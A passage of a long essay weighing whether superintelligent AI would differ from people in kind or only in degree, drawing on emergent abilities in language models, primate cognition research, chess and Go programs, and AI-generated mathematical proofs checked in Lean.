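Physics also sets limits, but most of them are remote. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. The speed of light would limit a very fast mind sooner. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind thinking a million times faster than a person. Such a mind could not spread across the planet and still think as one. Experiments also take time, as Pinker pointed out, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them.

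### Did language models gain abilities suddenly?

Developers build similar language models at many sizes, so these models, which learn to predict text, seemed to offer direct evidence that quantity can create new abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues took up Anderson's idea and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored close to zero on a test of short sums, but scores rose sharply at that size.

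Another of their examples is a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, so the problem had been a lack of scale rather than a missing faculty.

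*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. The arithmetic is the same as for compounding errors. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, it gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability of about q⁵. As q rises from 50% to 90% to 98%, the score for whole answers rises from 3% to 59% to 90%. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Testing on more questions showed that even the small models did better than chance.

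This is a good argument against treating the jumps as mysterious, but it doesn't make them unimportant. Someone who needs the total of an invoice gains nothing from an answer with four correct digits out of five. Employers often care about all-or-nothing scores, and by those scores a gradual improvement in accuracy can make a useless worker useful over a short range. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scores could disguise gradual progress, but they doubted that this explained every case. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the 2023 paper had ruled out emergence.

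Later research found that some jumps are real, but that their timing depends partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random details of training. They then tested the models on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that could do the longer sums and one of models that mostly could not. The clusters remained when the researchers used a smooth measure of error. The chance that a model would land in the successful cluster changed gradually with size.

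They also found a minimum depth. Models with only one layer of processing added numbers of familiar length perfectly but never learned to add the longer ones, however wide the researchers made that layer. For these models the gap was one of kind, because more of one resource (width) could not make up for a lack of another (depth). The experiment used small models and an artificial task, so it does not show that human minds lack some equivalent of a layer.

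*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when an ability appears. The researchers studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple repetition task, all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some runs of smaller models failed. Larger models also tended to succeed earlier in training. Each success came abruptly, when the model acquired the right attention patterns. These patterns determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied them into a version of the model saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability at once.

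In these experiments, extra size mostly made a model more likely to have an ability, and some small models had it too. Still, one model could do a task that another could not do at all. This gives some support to the expectation that larger AI systems will gain abilities their predecessors lack. It gives much less support to the idea that those abilities would be beyond human understanding, since the ones in these studies include addition and copying a pattern.

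### Overwhelming without being different in kind

DragonGod concluded that a superintelligence would differ from people only in degree, and would be much less powerful than many expect. Several forum users accepted the first conclusion but rejected the second. One of them, Thane Ruthenis, agreed that general intelligence is all or nothing and that people have it, but argued that people have barely enough memory, speed and freedom from bias to build a civilisation, because our ancestors began building one almost as soon as they could. On this view, saying that people would be like ants next to a superintelligence is wrong about how the minds work but fairly accurate about how much they can achieve.

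The evolutionary argument is a good reason to think there is plenty of room above the human level, but it doesn't measure how much each improvement would achieve. That depends on the task, as the examples of HAWK and the random password suggest.

John Wentworth, another participant, imagined a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The technological lead is small, and both people have the same kind of brain, but the lord has no idea what is going on. A patient teacher could explain it to him, but not during the fight. This comparison between humans is a better guide than the ants to how a difference of degree could decide a conflict. It is also less discouraging about work, because lords who could not make gunpowder hired gunners who could, and the gunners needed other people to dig saltpetre, cast the barrels and haul the guns.

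## What does the gap between humans and other animals show?

People who expect a difference of kind usually compare superintelligence and humans to humans and chimpanzees, rather than to a gunner and a medieval lord. Humans are the only known case of one sort of mind becoming vastly more powerful than its close relatives. What this case implies for AI depends on what caused the gap.

### Darwin and his critics

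In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that human minds differ greatly from those of even the cleverest animals, but that the difference is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He conceded that an ape could break nuts with a stone but would never think of shaping the stone into a tool. But he argued that memory, curiosity, imitation and reason all exist in other animals, at least in an early form. He suggested that if abstract thought is unique to humans, it may be a by-product of other advanced faculties, which may themselves result mainly from long use of a highly developed language.

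Darwin also compared ants with scale insects. A young female scale insect attaches herself to a plant, sucks its sap and never moves again, while ants build nests, keep aphids like cattle and go to war in organised bands. He thought this gap was wider than the one between humans and the highest of the other mammals. Other living insects fill the gap between ants and scale insects, but Darwin thought the species that once filled the gap between humans and apes had died out.

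Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that many animals learn relations they can perceive, such as whether two objects look alike, but claim that only humans reason about how one relation resembles another. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though nests and doghouses look nothing alike.

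Some of their evidence comes from a matching test. An animal shown two identical objects (AA) has to choose another identical pair (BB) over a mixed one (CD), and if shown a mixed pair, it has to choose another mixed pair. In one experiment, two baboons and two humans learned a version with 16 icons that were either all alike or all different, and both species could then do it with new icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the humans did about as well as before. The baboons also did as well when the two icons matched, but did no better than chance when they differed.

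Penn and colleagues conclude that the baboons were judging how varied the display looked. A standard measure of variety is entropy, where pᵢ is the share of the icons that are of type i:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A set of identical icons has zero entropy, whatever its size. A set of sixteen different icons has 4 bits of entropy, but a set of two has only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from zero. An animal could therefore pass the original test by responding to variety, without understanding sameness.

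This explains the baboons' odd pattern of errors well, but two baboons are a very small sample. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, replied that Penn and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. His experiments on pigeons and baboons had supplied part of their evidence.

The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Penn and colleagues describe the gap as a discontinuity "in the degree" to which minds approximate a system that combines symbols by rules, and they agree that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps. Darwin asked whether a series of small steps could connect apes to humans. Whether a living ape could gain a human ability with more time, memory or effort is a separate question, and it appears that no ape could learn algebra this way. Two living species can therefore differ in kind even if each differs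 from its ancestors only in degree.

### A larger primate brain

The human brain shows little sign of a break from other primate brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the nuclei left in suspension. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports an average of 86 billion neurons in a human brain, as expected for a primate brain of that size. She estimates 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. A rodent brain as large as a human's would hold only about 12 billion, because primates pack neurons more densely. She concludes that human abilities may simply come from having so many neurons.

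Herculano-Houzel had also predicted, wrongly, that humans have more neurons than any other animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and she now emphasises the cerebral cortex. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, compared with 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*.

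Even the number of cortical neurons probably can't explain the gap alone. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, describes three studies in which this number varied by about a factor of two or more between people. The lowest count was 7.2 billion, below the gorilla average. Counting methods differ, which makes the comparison with gorillas unreliable, but people at the low end presumably talked and read like everyone else.

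The arrangement of the neurons may matter too, though researchers disagree about how much it changed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. But Herculano-Houzel's team found that the region holds the same proportion of neurons in humans as in other primates.

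The genetic change may have been small. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size and structure mainly to the continuation of rapid foetal brain growth into early infancy, after changes in the activity of a few regulators.

### What small children do that apes do not

If humans were simply more intelligent in general, young children should beat apes at every kind of task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about objects and some were about other individuals. The children had been talking for about a year and were still years away from starting school.

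| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects but far better at learning from people. Herrmann and colleagues infer that humans evolved special skills for absorbing a culture, and that the rest of human cognition builds on them. But the children also did better at some physical puzzles about causes, so the researchers acknowledge that humans might instead specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

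The ages make the result hard to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would surely beat them at the physical tasks as well. But by that age the child would have had years of language and teaching, so comparing children and chimpanzees of similar ages would no longer separate the effects of the brain from those of culture.

Social skill cannot be the whole explanation. Herrmann and colleagues mention that domestic dogs outperform chimpanzees on social tasks, yet dogs have not built anything. Humans use their social skill to accumulate culture. Dean, Vale and colleagues (2014) note in *Human cumulative culture* that many animals have traditions and learn from one another, but only human culture is unambiguously cumulative, with each generation improving on what it received.

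Dean, Kendal and colleagues had earlier looked for the beginnings of this in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave a three-stage puzzle box, with a better reward at each stage, to groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees, and children aged three and four. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members reached the third stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it. The successful children taught each other with words, imitated each other and shared their rewards.

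Two objections weaken this result. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, which Dean later worked on, found that children can reach the third stage alone, so solving the box did not require a group. Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* quotes the researcher Horner, who thought the data showed that cumulative culture is rare in chimpanzees, not that it is absent.

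Two studies from 2024 support Horner's caution. Van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, and none opened it in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned to open it. Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open. No bee worked it out alone, and the trainers could teach the first step only by adding a temporary reward for it. Yet a third of the untrained bees learned both steps from trained ones, without getting that extra reward.

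Other animals can therefore learn from each other things they did not invent alone. What they lack is a long series of such steps, and a small difference in learning might be enough to explain that. Suppose each generation forgets a fraction l of its group's techniques and invents a new ones. The number of techniques then settles at:

K = a / l

If a group invents one technique per generation but forgets half of what it knows each generation, it never gets beyond two techniques, while a group that forgets 1% can build up to a hundred. If existing techniques also help people invent more, so that each generation adds a further fraction g of its stock, growth has no limit once g is larger than l, the fraction forgotten. Real cultures are messier, but the arithmetic shows how slightly better teaching could take a species from a few ways of using sticks to technology that keeps growing.

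### If a small change did this once

The gap between humans and other animals supports two opposite predictions about AI. On one reading, a modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that has walked on the Moon, so another modest improvement could produce something as far beyond humans as humans are beyond apes.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on the scale of intelligence, measured by neurons, brain structure or the work evolution had to do, though people tend to imagine them about as far apart as a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that needed ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore pass an ordinary person one day and Einstein the next. Scott Alexander summarises the argument in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his blog Slate Star Codex.

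Thane Ruthenis's argument that people are barely intelligent enough to build a civilisation supports the same reading. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, and evolution can't have improved the brain much in the fewer than 500 generations since. People today are therefore about as intelligent as the first people to build a civilisation, and it would be a strange coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed to do that were also the most any mind could have.

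The amount of energy neurons use strengthens this argument. In *In the Light of Evolution*, Herculano-Houzel calculates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs 516, around a quarter of what the body uses. An ape living on raw food would hardly have enough hours in the day to feed such a brain. She suggests that cooking made it possible. If food limited the brain's growth, its present size doesn't indicate that more intelligence would have been useless, and that limit doesn't apply to a data centre.

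The timing of civilisation is harder to explain. Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the modern range. *Homo heidelbergensis* lived more than 300,000 years ago, so if civilisation depended on neurons, our relatives had enough of them hundreds of thousands of years before farming began. Perhaps the brain later changed in some way that a neuron count misses, or perhaps farming had to wait for a stable climate. But knowledge may also have had to accumulate first, in which case the brain was never the only bottleneck. There could still be plenty of room above the human level, but it is less clear that a better brain would quickly lead to power.

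### A step from none to some

The philosopher Magnus Vinding defends the opposite reading in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Humans have an advanced symbolic language and technology that improves from generation to generation, while chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no such technology. He calls these zero-to-one differences and argues that each can happen only once. After a species goes from no physics to some physics, it can only improve its physics. Future AI may predict the motion of the planets slightly better than people do, but people already predict it very well.

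Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand people, Hanson wrote, mainly because "they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension". Humans have abstract concepts and several sciences of the mind, so they can understand a good deal about minds much more capable than their own. Ramez Naam makes the same point about a computer the size of the solar system. Physics limits how much it could compute and how fast its parts could communicate, and people can already work out those limits.

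This is a good argument that superhuman AI wouldn't be completely incomprehensible to people. But people can know the limits on a system without understanding what it does within them. For example, an auditor may know that a company can't spend more than it can raise, and still have no idea what its engineers are building.

Vinding's claim that the step cannot happen again is weaker. The first invention of language cannot be repeated, but there could be other abilities that humans lack entirely, and copying minds exactly is one. Whether a change counts as going from none to some also depends on how one describes it. Vinding treats modern energy use as a new ability and a larger power station as more of the same, but someone who had never seen a power station might call the station the new ability.

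Vinding's better argument is that most of the gap opened between early humans and modern ones, not between chimpanzees and early humans. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics, but there was nobody to teach them. In his view, human power comes from networks of people and the books and tools they leave behind, and a single human brain achieves little in isolation. Penn and colleagues quote the psychologists Tomasello and Rakoczy, who thought the mind of a child who grew up alone on a desert island would differ only a little from an ape's.

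Penn and colleagues disagree, because they think hierarchical sentences would be useless to a creature without hierarchical thoughts. Two replies to their article give culture a larger role. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, asks whether external symbol systems produced the discontinuity. Gentner and Christie (2008) think that humans have an inborn talent for relations, and that this talent and language strengthen each other. Some evidence favours these replies, since chimpanzees that had used tokens as symbols passed the matching test with only two items. But three orangutans and a gorilla with no training in symbols passed a more complex version of the test. Penn and colleagues also think an animal could pass such tests by judging how varied the items are.

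Vinding concludes that a machine with a somewhat better brain would not suddenly overpower everyone, because humans did not get their power from brains alone. This conclusion is premature, because ten billion copies of an AI exchanging what they learn would form a society of their own, and they would start with the knowledge already in human books.

### Why is the human range so wide?

If Yudkowsky's scale is right, computers should cross the range of human ability almost at once. The researcher Katja Grace found that they usually don't. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst players to beating the best, and progress in many other fields also took decades. Alexander, who had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, wrote in 2017 that her evidence puzzled him.

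Vinding uses chess to argue that there is little room above humans. A beginner has a rating of around 300, an expert 2,000 or more, and Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2,882. Vinding cites an estimate that a perfect player would be rated around 3,600. That would put Carlsen about 700 points below perfection and more than 2,500 above a beginner. Ratings predict results, so that a player rated d points below an opponent can expect an average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of:

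E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With a gap of 700 points, the weaker player's expected score is about 0.017 per game, or fewer than two points in a hundred games. A gap that looks small beside the whole human range still means losing nearly every time. Chess may also be a poor guide to how much room for improvement there is in other fields, because nobody can play better than perfectly, and engineering and biology have no known equivalent of perfect play. Stronger chess players also draw more of their games, which leaves less difference for ratings to measure.

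Alexander considered several explanations for the wide range of human intelligence. Grace's theory is that harmful mutations constantly appear and damage some brains more than others. Most machines work worse when a random part breaks, so large differences between people don't show that a better brain is easy to build. Alexander thought this left the main puzzle unsolved, since the distance from a mouse to an average person should still be far larger than the effect of any damage.

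Another theory is that the brain is powerful but poorly suited to chess. In this theory, a chess player is like a child whose expensive gaming computer runs only *Minecraft*, so the child has to build a calculator out of blocks in the game. A bad player might be using almost none of the brain's capacity, while a master might be using a good deal of it.

Alexander thought the theory that fitted best was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are enormous. If a mouse scored 10 and a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot might score 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. He noted that the largest and smallest brains in a sample of 46 men differed by about as much as the smallest did from a chimpanzee's. If the theory is right, AI would take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution made this huge leap quickly, which would suggest that intelligence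 is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared this to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

One of Alexander's readers pointed out that early chess programs relied on searching through sequences of moves, which human masters mostly don't do. That is why computers needed about a million times more power to get from novice to champion. In chess, at least, the decades this took reflect how much computation search requires rather than the distance between a novice's brain and a champion's. A beginner and Carlsen may have very similar brains, but Carlsen has spent years learning from centuries of recorded games. Yudkowsky's scale and Grace's histories can both be right, because the scale compares brains and the histories compare performance, which also depends on knowledge and practice.

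### How much one case can support

The gap between humans and apes is a single case. The human lineage gained a larger brain, language, cooperation and teaching together, so nobody can work out from the outcome how much each contributed. The leap may also look more likely than it was, because only a species that made it can ask why it happened. Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans but no technology, and Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do but died out. A modest change in the brain produced enormous power once, in one of several large-brained lineages, which is weak evidence that the next change would do the same.

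Early humans had to invent everything they knew, while developers train language models on what people have already written. The delay of hundreds of thousands of years in human progress is therefore not a reason to expect AI to progress slowly. Because the models begin with human concepts, AI is also less alien than the comparison between humans and other animals implies.

Chimpanzees differ from humans in all four senses of "difference of kind". They can't follow human science, match its results, or exchange promises with people, and they would add nothing to the work of an office. The comparison therefore encourages people to expect all four differences from a superintelligence. But the lack of a shared language is much of the reason chimpanzees can't exchange promises with people, and part of why people don't trade with animals. AI systems already take instructions and answer in ordinary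 English.

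## What does AI that already exceeds people show about the gap?

The comparison with animals is indirect evidence about AI. More direct evidence comes from fields where AI already exceeds the best people and experts have tried to understand what it does. If the comprehension claim were true of these systems, experts would be unable to understand some of what the systems do, however long they studied it.

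### What chess and Go players learned

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It became much stronger than any person, so it might contain ideas about chess that nobody has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

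AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it was unlike what they found in human games and a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples. The four grandmasters first tried positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and all four did better when they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

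Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has knowledge that people lacked but can grasp. This counts against the comprehension claim, though only for the concepts they tested. They favoured this result by excluding concepts that another program could not learn before showing any to the grandmasters. They also tested only four players, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Shin et al. (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, judging each against the choice of a superhuman program. According to Scientific American, the quality of human decisions hardly changed for 66 years, then began to rise after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat leading players in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to try new moves more often and earlier in the game. New moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but Shin et al. found that they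 became associated with better decisions afterwards.

Some of this may be imitation, since a player who memorises a program's openings will score well when a program rates the moves. But professionals did learn something from AlphaGo and its successors that they hadn't learned from decades of playing one another. They may still not play well enough to beat the programs consistently. Understanding a good move after seeing it is easier than finding it during a game, so people can come to understand the programs' moves while remaining far less able to find them. A player who always loses to a program might still help it, as people once did in teams that combined people and chess programs, so these results don't settle the contribution claim.

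### Why checking can be easier than finding

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computation problems require, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose Mark Zuckerberg asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and three billion users form more than 10²²⁰⁰ such groups. But the employee can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs.

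The P versus NP problem is the question of whether a fast way to check answers always implies a fast way to find them. It is still open, but most experts expect the answer to be no. Aaronson put the chance of this at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Finding mathematical proofs is one case of the problem. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short formal one.

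People might therefore be able to check results they could never have found. But human readers are slow and make mistakes, and much of the checking in mathematics now relies on a program called Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a part of Lean called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The person running the check doesn't need to know what the proof is about.

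The mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four things to check about a Lean proof from an AI, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can deal with the last three. The first requires someone, or something, that knows what mathematicians meant by the theorem.

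A successful check also doesn't show that a written version of the proof is right. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof published with it. Someone who studied the written version would have followed a different argument from the one Lean accepted.

### Reading proofs that AI found

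In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with AI solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He recalls in Computational Complexity that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his informal proofs.

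This is strong evidence for the reach claim, at least for mathematics as a whole. It is weaker evidence for any single problem, because people were close to solving some of them. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours spread of an AI proof of one famous conjecture. AI also fails often. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

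Experts' attempts to read the proofs are a better test of comprehension. VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November 2026, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Larger grids have more products, each with one number from every row and column. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half, while the permanent adds them all. This seems to make the permanent much harder to compute. For a 100-by-100 grid, a standard method computes the determinant in about a million steps, but the best known methods for the permanent need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. VP ≠ VNP means that no arrangement of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n-by-n grid in a number of steps that grows only as a power of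 n. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant multiple of (log n)^(4/3).

Fortnow outlined Anthropic's proof the next day in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof divides the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Mathematicians have used this method since the nineteenth century, and Fortnow had written a survey of it in 2000. Aaronson called diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", though he said he understood little of the proofs so far. Neither proof used geometric complexity theory, a research programme developed partly to solve this problem. The AI systems had found an approach that experts missed, but its main ideas were familiar.

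The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much stranger. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In texts that her husband, Aaronson, published in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she said OpenAI's paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help. The proof uses a new kind of code, or way of representing information, that she called "some alien craziness". She still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

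This proof supports the comprehension claim more than the others do, but only weakly. Within a day of the paper's release, Moshkovitz could identify the new code, explain roughly how it was built and compare it with older ones. When she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one component of the proof was for, it put together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. She also expected people to learn a lot "from the aliens". Her exchange with Astra also counts against the dealing claim, since the model did what she asked.

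Human proofs can also be badly written and slow to understand. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that his adviser asked him in 1985 to read a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. He spent many hours checking every step but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. He understood the result properly only years later, after he and Sophie Laplante had written a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous human proofs. So when an expert can check a proof without understanding it, that does not necessarily mean its author had a different kind of mind.

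### Seventeen million lines

The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by little more than the square root of n. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a more general version that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at twenty a day would take 34 years.

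Checking the proof took about a day. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed, that the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel also accepted them. But McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard in *After the heroes*: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thought mathematicians would probably take years to explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

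Most of the length turned out to be unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein had meanwhile used several AI models to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It was incomplete because it reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving them. By 1 December, Jack Thorne was able to lecture on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes.

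People have understood some other results much faster. Within days of OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the argument, according to Computational Complexity. In May, an OpenAI model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, Quanta Magazine reports.

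So far, the obstacles to understanding these proofs (length, poor explanation and unfamiliar ideas) look like differences of degree, and experts are making progress on all three. But a few weeks of reading is too little to rule out the comprehension claim. People are also using AI to shorten and explain the proofs, so their progress shows what they can understand with a capable teacher, not what they could have worked out alone. This is consistent with universality, which allows people to use any tools.

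The effect on human contribution is less clear. According to Torres's summary, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes wrote that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. AI is also taking over some of the checking. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. When Ravi Vakil published the proof, readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours.

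Mathematicians still have reasons to do the work themselves. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimated that AI made him only about 50% more productive, although it could often do in minutes what would have taken him hours, because he counts understanding as part of doing mathematics and that limits his speed. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. People may soon add little to the list of true theorems, but they will still have to do some of the work themselves if the aim is for people to understand mathematics.

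### Fields with a low ceiling

AI seems to have plenty of room to surpass the best people in mathematics, but it may have much less in some other fields. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform them at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

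The reason for expecting a ceiling in forecasting is that some events are partly random. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If p is 70%, someone who forecasts 60% can expect a score of 0.22. A perfect forecaster can still expect 0.21, all of it from the first term, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

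A small difference in scores can still be worth a lot. A market might sell a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if an event happens. A forecaster who knows the true probability is 70% makes an average profit of 10p on each ticket, or 17%. The ceiling on accuracy also depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may look random to someone who has read ten polls, but much less random to a system that has read every local newspaper.

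In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still beat the best language model on its test, ForecastBench, scoring 0.081 to the model's 0.101 (lower is better). From the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. Models have improved greatly since that comparison, so it gives little support for a lasting human lead. But AI catching up would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they predicted only that AI would not get far ahead.

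In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take a quiz while either a person or an AI model tried to persuade them to choose particular answers. The quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. The AI was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers and cost the quiz-takers money. However, the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or salespeople, and giving a wrong quiz answer is a much smaller sacrifice than handing over one's savings.

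*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that AI changed people's political views mostly by making many factual claims. The methods that made it more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. This looks like a difference of degree, because a well-informed person also persuades with factual claims but cannot produce as many so quickly.

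A low ceiling on performance in some fields weakens the reach claim there, but it does not protect people's jobs. If AI forecasts no better than an expert but does so in seconds for a few pence, an employer may not need the expert.

### Uneven abilities

Even within mathematics, AI is much better at some tasks than others. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that Claude was perhaps not as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's unreleased model, but better at writing them up. dynomight found AI good at some steps of doing mathematics but still pretty bad at others. Saving hours on one step sped up the whole job less than one might expect, because the other steps still had to be done.

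This counts against the contribution claim for now, because a person can improve the result by doing the parts that AI does badly. How long that lasts depends on how quickly AI gets better at those parts.

### Can one number measure the gap?

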